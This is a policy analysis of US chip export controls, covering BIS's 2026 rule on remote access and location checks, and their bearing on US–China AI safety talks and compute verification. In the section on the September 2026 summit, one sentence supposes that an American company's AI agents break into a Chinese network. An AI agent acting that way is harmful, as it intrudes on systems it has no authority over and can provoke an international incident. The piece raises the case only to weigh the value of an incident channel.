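### What a location check can prove

The usual location check, as in Belfield's proposal, times a chip's reply to a challenge from a trusted server. The challenge is a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old answer.

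Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d in kilometres must satisfy:

d ≤ 300 × t / 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must therefore be within 300 kilometres of that server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A relay in Singapore would not help a smuggler, because the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back.

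A fast reply shows that the chip is near, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested, and a missing one may only mean that the owner has switched the chip off. A slow or missing reply therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but BIS would have to treat either as a reason to send an inspector. The test is also too coarse near a border. The same 300-kilometre radius around a server in Hanoi would include part of southern China, so investigators would need several servers and faster replies to rule out a short move across the border.

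The location check works only if the key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap device in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia has developed optional software, starting with Blackwell chips, that estimates a chip's location from response delays, but a customer who plans to smuggle chips is unlikely to install it.

A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it. The Chip Security Act would therefore do nothing about remote access, and an exporter could comply with it fully while supplying a data centre whose customers are Chinese.

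### A limit of 12 million TPP

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress to act, BIS issued its own rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.

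An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

That is 95 servers of eight chips each. The limit is lower for newer chips, at 334 B200s or 223 B300s by National Law Review's count. The AI diffusion rule would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence.

A Chinese company that stayed just below the limit could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. But it would need almost 13 years to perform 10^26 operations if the chips ran at a third of their top 16-bit speed. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a leading model in one rented data centre, but it leaves ample computing power for smaller models.

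To stop a company from getting around the limit by renting, for example, 700 chips in each of ten places, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole" even if only a network connects them. This would probably cover a customer that trained one model across ten sites. It might not cover a customer that ran separate copies of a finished model at ten unconnected sites, so the limit looks stricter for training models than for running them.

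The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences to sell the best chips directly to the same Chinese customers, but it reviews rental applications case by case, so officials could allow a good deal of renting to continue.

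The biggest gap is in the United States itself. National Law Review points out that a chip in an American data centre has never been exported, so the new control doesn't apply to it. A Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier in Johor could instead look for a supplier in Virginia. American authorities can inspect a data centre there, but the rule doesn't require the operator to check for Chinese customers. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because it would control access whether or not the chip had been exported.

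### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller cannot see who rents the chips it sold, so BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. Ignorance used to be a seller's best defence. Now, if the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

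Data centres have to check more than the customer's identity. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A start-up in Singapore could not simply rent 5,000 chips and pass the resulting model to a client in Beijing. But a data centre will find it much harder to learn what a customer does with a model than to look up where the customer is registered.

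BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems" that only rank, filter or suggest products and content. ByteDance could rent any number of chips to choose videos for TikTok users, as long as its supplier reported the arrangement. A system that generates text or images would not qualify, but the same chips can do either job, so BIS would have to rely heavily on the supplier's report. The exception may also be narrower than it looks, because Katten noticed that the rule's introduction contradicts it by giving operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

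### Five countries, and an exemption for American companies

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with Washington. It also threatened to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or to give them a worse position in the control system.

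Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it shipped and to whom. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence to buy the same chips that Microsoft can buy without one, which will tend to increase American firms' share of computing power in the region. BIS has a practical reason for the difference, since it can investigate and fine an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The exemption does not cover renting, so an American company that gives Chinese customers more than 12 million TPP from a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence, as any other company would.

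Chinese companies could also get foreign computing power by designing their own chips and ordering them from a factory abroad. BIS has now removed some of the ways a factory could show that such a chip was not controlled. The change also affects other countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers from Israel, a close American ally, will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

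### The argument from misuse

BIS justifies the rule mainly as a way to prevent misuse. In the opening pages, it warns that large amounts of computing power could help hostile countries develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, steal algorithms and spread "weaponized disinformation". The concern is misuse by states, as it was in the 2022 controls, and the restrictions are just as broad. BIS wants to "undermine the ability" of companies from these countries to train advanced models with American chips, including companies with no connection to the military.

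The rule would hardly affect criminals or terrorists, because they need far fewer than 758 chips and the checks cover a customer's ownership, not its intentions. A gang from an unrestricted country could rent 50 H100s without anyone having to check why. The rule is poorly suited even to stopping disinformation, because the exception covers the systems that decide which posts people see.

The opening list does not include the dangers of a careless race or concentrated power. Supporters did bring up the competition with China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect American leadership in the race for superintelligence, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule is better designed for that aim, because it limits the large clusters that a rival developer needs in the countries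 where Chinese companies had gone to find them.

### A Commerce rule that Treasury wrote

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale took the wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

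Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that could not account for some 50,000 Nvidia processors. Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room for not putting the company on the Entity List, according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), though the Commerce Department denied this. Bessent then complained on television that several agencies had wanted to list Megaspeed for months but that "Commerce has the pen", according to *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026). Trump defended the delay as a way to avoid a "blow-up with China", *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* (Hindustan Times) reported.

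It is less clear how the two sides divided over the rule. Politico reported that Bessent had pushed it through. But days before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people who said Commerce was finishing it, so the department may have done more of the work than the press release suggests.

The timing also attracted suspicion. Jensen Huang had just resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thought the controversy had driven the government to act. That may explain why the rule came out that week, but the House had already approved the idea ten months earlier.

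### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of items. Renting out a chip doesn't move it, so BIS has to argue that a data centre's continued use of its own hardware becomes a transfer when it takes on a new customer. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports every part of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more power, but then claimed much of that power without that legislation.

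The argument is strongest for new shipments. BIS has long required licences for exports it expects to be put to a forbidden use, and it can apply the same principle to a chip on its way to a data centre with Chinese customers. The argument is weaker for a Malaysian company that bought its chips legally years ago and now wants to sell computing time. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift.

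A court may never decide the question. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for challenging a regulation, so a company would have to show that BIS had gone beyond its legal authority altogether. The company would also be suing the agency that decides whether it gets more chips. Most data centres that depend on Nvidia will probably comply, even if their lawyers doubt the legal theory.

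### China's threat, and the weeks since

China's Commerce Ministry objected the day after the release and threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) in Global Times, a state newspaper. The threat had some weight because the two countries had an unwritten bargain under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. The rule strained that bargain in the same week that Trump and Xi were due to meet.

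Investors expected the rule to reduce Chinese developers' computing power and bring Chinese chip factories more customers, as critics of the controls also predict. NDTV Profit reported that shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6% at one point, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

By late November, Nvidia had halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report republished by CNA, although the BIS rule only required licences there. Lutnick agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

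National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centre operators are likely to ask what counts as linked, and who has to prove that a system is only a recommender system. The comment period closes four weeks before the first data centres need their licences, which leaves BIS little time to change the rule before then.

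## Whether chip controls leave room for safety cooperation with China

The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to China's official summary, which does not mention chips, the two leaders promised to cooperate more on AI. Critics have long warned that the controls leave little room for such cooperation, while supporters say they give China a reason to cooperate.

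### Trust and leverage

Critics argue that no safety agreement can work without China, and that China won't join one with a country that is trying to hold it back. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that American policy had already blocked progress towards an international safety regime. For example, Washington had blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organisations, which made it harder for them to take part in international conferences. He suggests relaxing the controls on chips used to run models, as a way to build confidence.

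Chinese scholars make a similar argument. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. Both governments can see whether a shipment of chips gets a licence, which is easier to check than a promise to be careful.

Supporters of the controls reply that a country has little reason to stop racing if it expects to win. If the United States gave up its advantage in chips before negotiating, China would have less to gain from a deal. Some add that China has already taken offence, so lifting the controls now would give up the advantage without repairing the damage. In an ambitious version of the argument, from a 2024 essay that Triolo quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a coalition of democracies that would withhold chips from its adversaries until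 they were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The adversaries would stop competing with the democracies and share in the benefits of AI. Beijing would have to concede far more under that bargain than under a limit on dangerous training runs.

If the critics are right, China should respond to new controls by canceling talks or offering less in them, and relaxing the controls should help. If the supporters are right, China should accept more burdensome limits as its chip shortage worsens.

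### What Washington would have to offer

Leverage depends on what Beijing thinks will happen to the controls if it agrees to limits. Suppose that without controls an agreement is worth D to China and racing is worth R, and that the controls cost China c. Beijing sees a chance q that Washington would lift the controls in return for an agreement. It can then expect D − (1 − q)c if it agrees and R − c if it races, so it should agree if:

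D + qc > R

If Washington never offers to lift a control, Beijing has no chance of relief, so the controls give it no extra reason to agree, however much they hurt. If racing is worth 6 to Beijing, an agreement is worth 4, and the controls reduce either payoff by 5 unless lifted, Beijing should agree only if it sees more than a 40% chance of relief. The controls therefore give Washington leverage only if Beijing has some trust in its promise to lift them.

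The formula assumes that a chip shortage hurts China as much under an agreement as in a race. But if the agreement limited large training runs, China would need fewer chips, so even controls that Washington meant to keep would give China some reason to sign.

Washington has done little to make safety cooperation with China more likely. US reversals over the H20 chip gave Beijing little reason to rely on American promises, and none of the published terms for selling the H20 or the H200 included a Chinese promise about AI safety.

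The two governments have made a deal on export controls that did not involve AI safety. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both sides then shelved their measures, CNA reports. Because China got relief by threatening American industry, it may have concluded that rare earths give it more leverage than promises about AI.

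The chip ban may also be hurting Beijing less than it did. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) argues that Beijing no longer treats relief from the controls as a top priority, because they push Chinese companies towards the domestic suppliers it wants them to use. Beijing is already blocking H200s, so it would have little interest in an offer of more. Chipmaking equipment probably matters more. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill in Congress to restrict it further would cross "a pretty big red line for China".

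### From Bletchley to Lima

The table lists the main meetings at which the two governments discussed AI, or might have.

| Meeting | Agreed on AI | Said about chips | Chip controls at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on AI risks, with 26 other countries and the EU | Nothing in the declaration | 2022 rule; BIS had just published the 2023 rule |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | China protested against US restrictions | 2023 rule |
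| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi criticised technology restrictions | 2023 rule; memory controls came 16 days later |
| South Korea, October 2025 | Nothing announced; Xi proposed cooperation | Blackwell not discussed, according to a US official | 2023 and 2024 rules; H20 sales allowed |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks between the governments | US accounts conflict | As before, but BIS was licensing H200s |
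| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | No agreement | As in May |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | More cooperation; humans in military decisions, according to a US official | Nothing in China's summary | As in September, plus the rule on rented chips |

China continued to take part in talks on AI as the Biden administration tightened chip controls. BIS published its 2023 rule two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November, and China still signed the summit's declaration. Later that month, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

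Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chinese officials protested American restrictions on their AI industry, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later joined Anthropic and argued for tighter controls. The protest shows that Beijing connected chips with safety, as the critics say, but Beijing made it at the talks instead of staying away.

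The Geneva talks had no second round. Fudan University blames the new Trump administration, which never put one on the agenda. That can't be the whole explanation, since eight months passed between the talks and Trump's inauguration. Neither government publicly blamed the chip controls, though Beijing does break off talks in protest. In July 2024, for example, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

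The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was the most specific result of the Biden years. It required little of either country, because neither was known to be planning to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. The leaders did not agree on a way to check compliance, and the United States did not relax any chip controls in return.

### The revival of talks under Trump

At first the Trump administration showed less interest in joint statements on AI than China did. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the United States refused to. When Trump met Xi in South Korea that October, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate. The Diplomat reported that it was unclear how the White House responded.

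The talks resumed after the two leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no similar American announcement. When reporters asked Trump which guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web.

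American officials also disagreed about whether chips had come up. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not talked about export controls. Trump first said the subject "didn't come up" and then that it did. Around the time of the meeting, Washington approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or 750,000 in all. The critics could cite this as a case where relaxing the controls coincided with better talks. But none of the chips had arrived, and Fudan University reports that Beijing disliked the terms. Beijing feared that chips passing through the United States for testing might arrive with backdoors.

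Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China wanted guardrails for the same reason. He also said the talks would aim to keep advanced models from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Fudan University sees such access as a threat both governments can accept as shared. If so, China had a reason to talk that did not depend on its supply of chips.

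### September 2026: a channel without a deal on chips

The two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that, at talks before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

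The leaders agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, in which officials would exchange views on risks and benefits. They were to meet again by November. The leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but the White House did not say what would count as an incident. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington might have to decide whether to admit it before China noticed. Such a break-in is plausible, given the attack on Hugging Face in July.

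A warning channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because it can keep one from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel does not limit what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This fits half of the leverage argument, since a country that is behind has reason to want limits on the leader. Trump himself said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. But the other half requires the leader to use its advantage to get an agreement, and Trump treated the lead as a reason not to share anything, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree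 to set up AI safety channel*).

The summit left the chip controls unchanged, but the two sides still reached small agreements on other subjects. They extended their trade truce by two months, continued work on cutting tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

### Shenzhen, and then Miami

Bessent said in a speech that work on the dialogue had begun, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November. He expected officials to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A broader China–US Political Dialogue met in Beijing the next day, according to UA.News' *China and US hold dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026), but that was a meeting of party representatives, businesspeople and scholars. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a formal session of the AI dialogue,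 so the dialogue may have missed its deadline.

BIS had released its rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures, but Xi still gave Trump a rare airport welcome. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China's summary of the meeting called for more coordination on AI risks but did not mention chip restrictions. It also reports that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident channel, which is weaker than the White House's September announcement.

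Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

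The new rule did not stop China from promising cooperation, but it could damage the talks meant to follow. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal, because China saw the infighting in Washington and didn't know whom to talk to. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the test would be whether officials could turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements.

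Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investor site, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as likely subjects. It also reports that China announced at the end of November export controls on some walking and wheeled robots, and that restrictions on certain AI products may follow. These measures may be the threatened countermeasures, though the article doesn't connect them with the chip rule.

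### What seven meetings can show

American chip controls were in force at all seven meetings, so these can't be compared with a meeting held without controls. The controls also changed during the same period that the United States got a new president, both countries raised and lowered tariffs, and China discovered how much pressure it could apply with rare earths. Taiwan mattered throughout. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* reports that after the May summit, Chinese officials called Taiwan the "most important issue" between the two countries, while the White House left it out of its fact sheet.

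An AI dialogue may be a by-product of a trade truce, since it is an easy way to show goodwill. In NDTV's report on Shenzhen, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the spiral of new export controls and had reason to stay close to Trump. The threat of more controls would then give the US some leverage, but it would encourage China to stay on good terms with Trump rather than accept limits on AI. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that summits would not change America's choice to compete with China and that people should not have "excessive illusions".

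AI was also changing. By May 2026 Bessent was describing a "step change" in the power of one model, and the incident channel came after the attack on Hugging Face. New dangers explain the two governments' choice of topics better than the state of the chip controls does.

Even so, the record is enough to reject the critics' strongest claim, that the controls rule out cooperation. China signed a declaration, attended talks and proposed cooperation while Washington was tightening the controls. Similarly, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades during the Cold War, while the two superpowers set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests and missiles. A milder claim, that the controls make China less open and less willing to accept inspections, fits the Geneva protest and remains plausible.

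Supporters have less evidence, because in three years of meetings China has not accepted any limit that would visibly slow its AI development. But Washington has not publicly asked for one or offered to lift a control in exchange, so nobody has really tried using the controls as leverage. A fair test would be to offer a specific trade, such as easier access to chips for running models in return for letting inspectors into the largest data centres.

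### Checking an agreement through chips

If the two countries agreed to notify each other before training any model with more than 10^26 operations, each would want proof that the other was complying, and chips could provide some of it. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and work out the most computing it could do. The timed location check proposed in Congress could show whether the chips were still there. Usage records could show whether the owner had used them for one huge training run or thousands of small jobs.

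Ansari rates 20 such methods by how close they are to working. Cloud companies already record chip type, hours used and power drawn for billing. Software can identify AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

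Inspectors enforcing a treaty would want a meter inside each chip that counts operations and can't be secretly reset. The H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them through the chip's built-in software. One proposed design would put 10,000 tiny security blocks on each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Each block would have an allowance of computation that runs down with use. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to deploy them widely. If they had started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the meters would not be widespread before late 2031.

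Ansari thinks it may be enough for tampering with the meters to leave visible traces, as with nuclear inspections, even if the meters can be broken.

Export controls help with some parts of safety cooperation. BIS already collects buyers' names and shipment sizes, and the rule on rented chips requires data centres to investigate their customers. The narrow supply chain that makes the controls possible would also let a few governments require a meter in most of the world's advanced chips.

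But the controls give buyers a reason to hide chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If inspectors found 90% of them, the remaining 66,000 could still perform 10^26 operations in under eight weeks, assuming they could all work together and ran at a third of their top speed. Selling chips legally and recording them in a registry would leave fewer hidden chips to find. The controls also move Chinese customers towards Huawei, and Washington can't require Huawei to put meters in its chips. Ansari warns that the period in which a few countries make nearly all advanced chips may end before the meters are ready.

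China would also have to trust the devices. Given its suspicions about the H20, it would probably trust a meter designed and tested by engineers from both countries more than one imposed by Washington. It would need to inspect American data centres too, but export controls produce almost no information about chips that never leave the United States.
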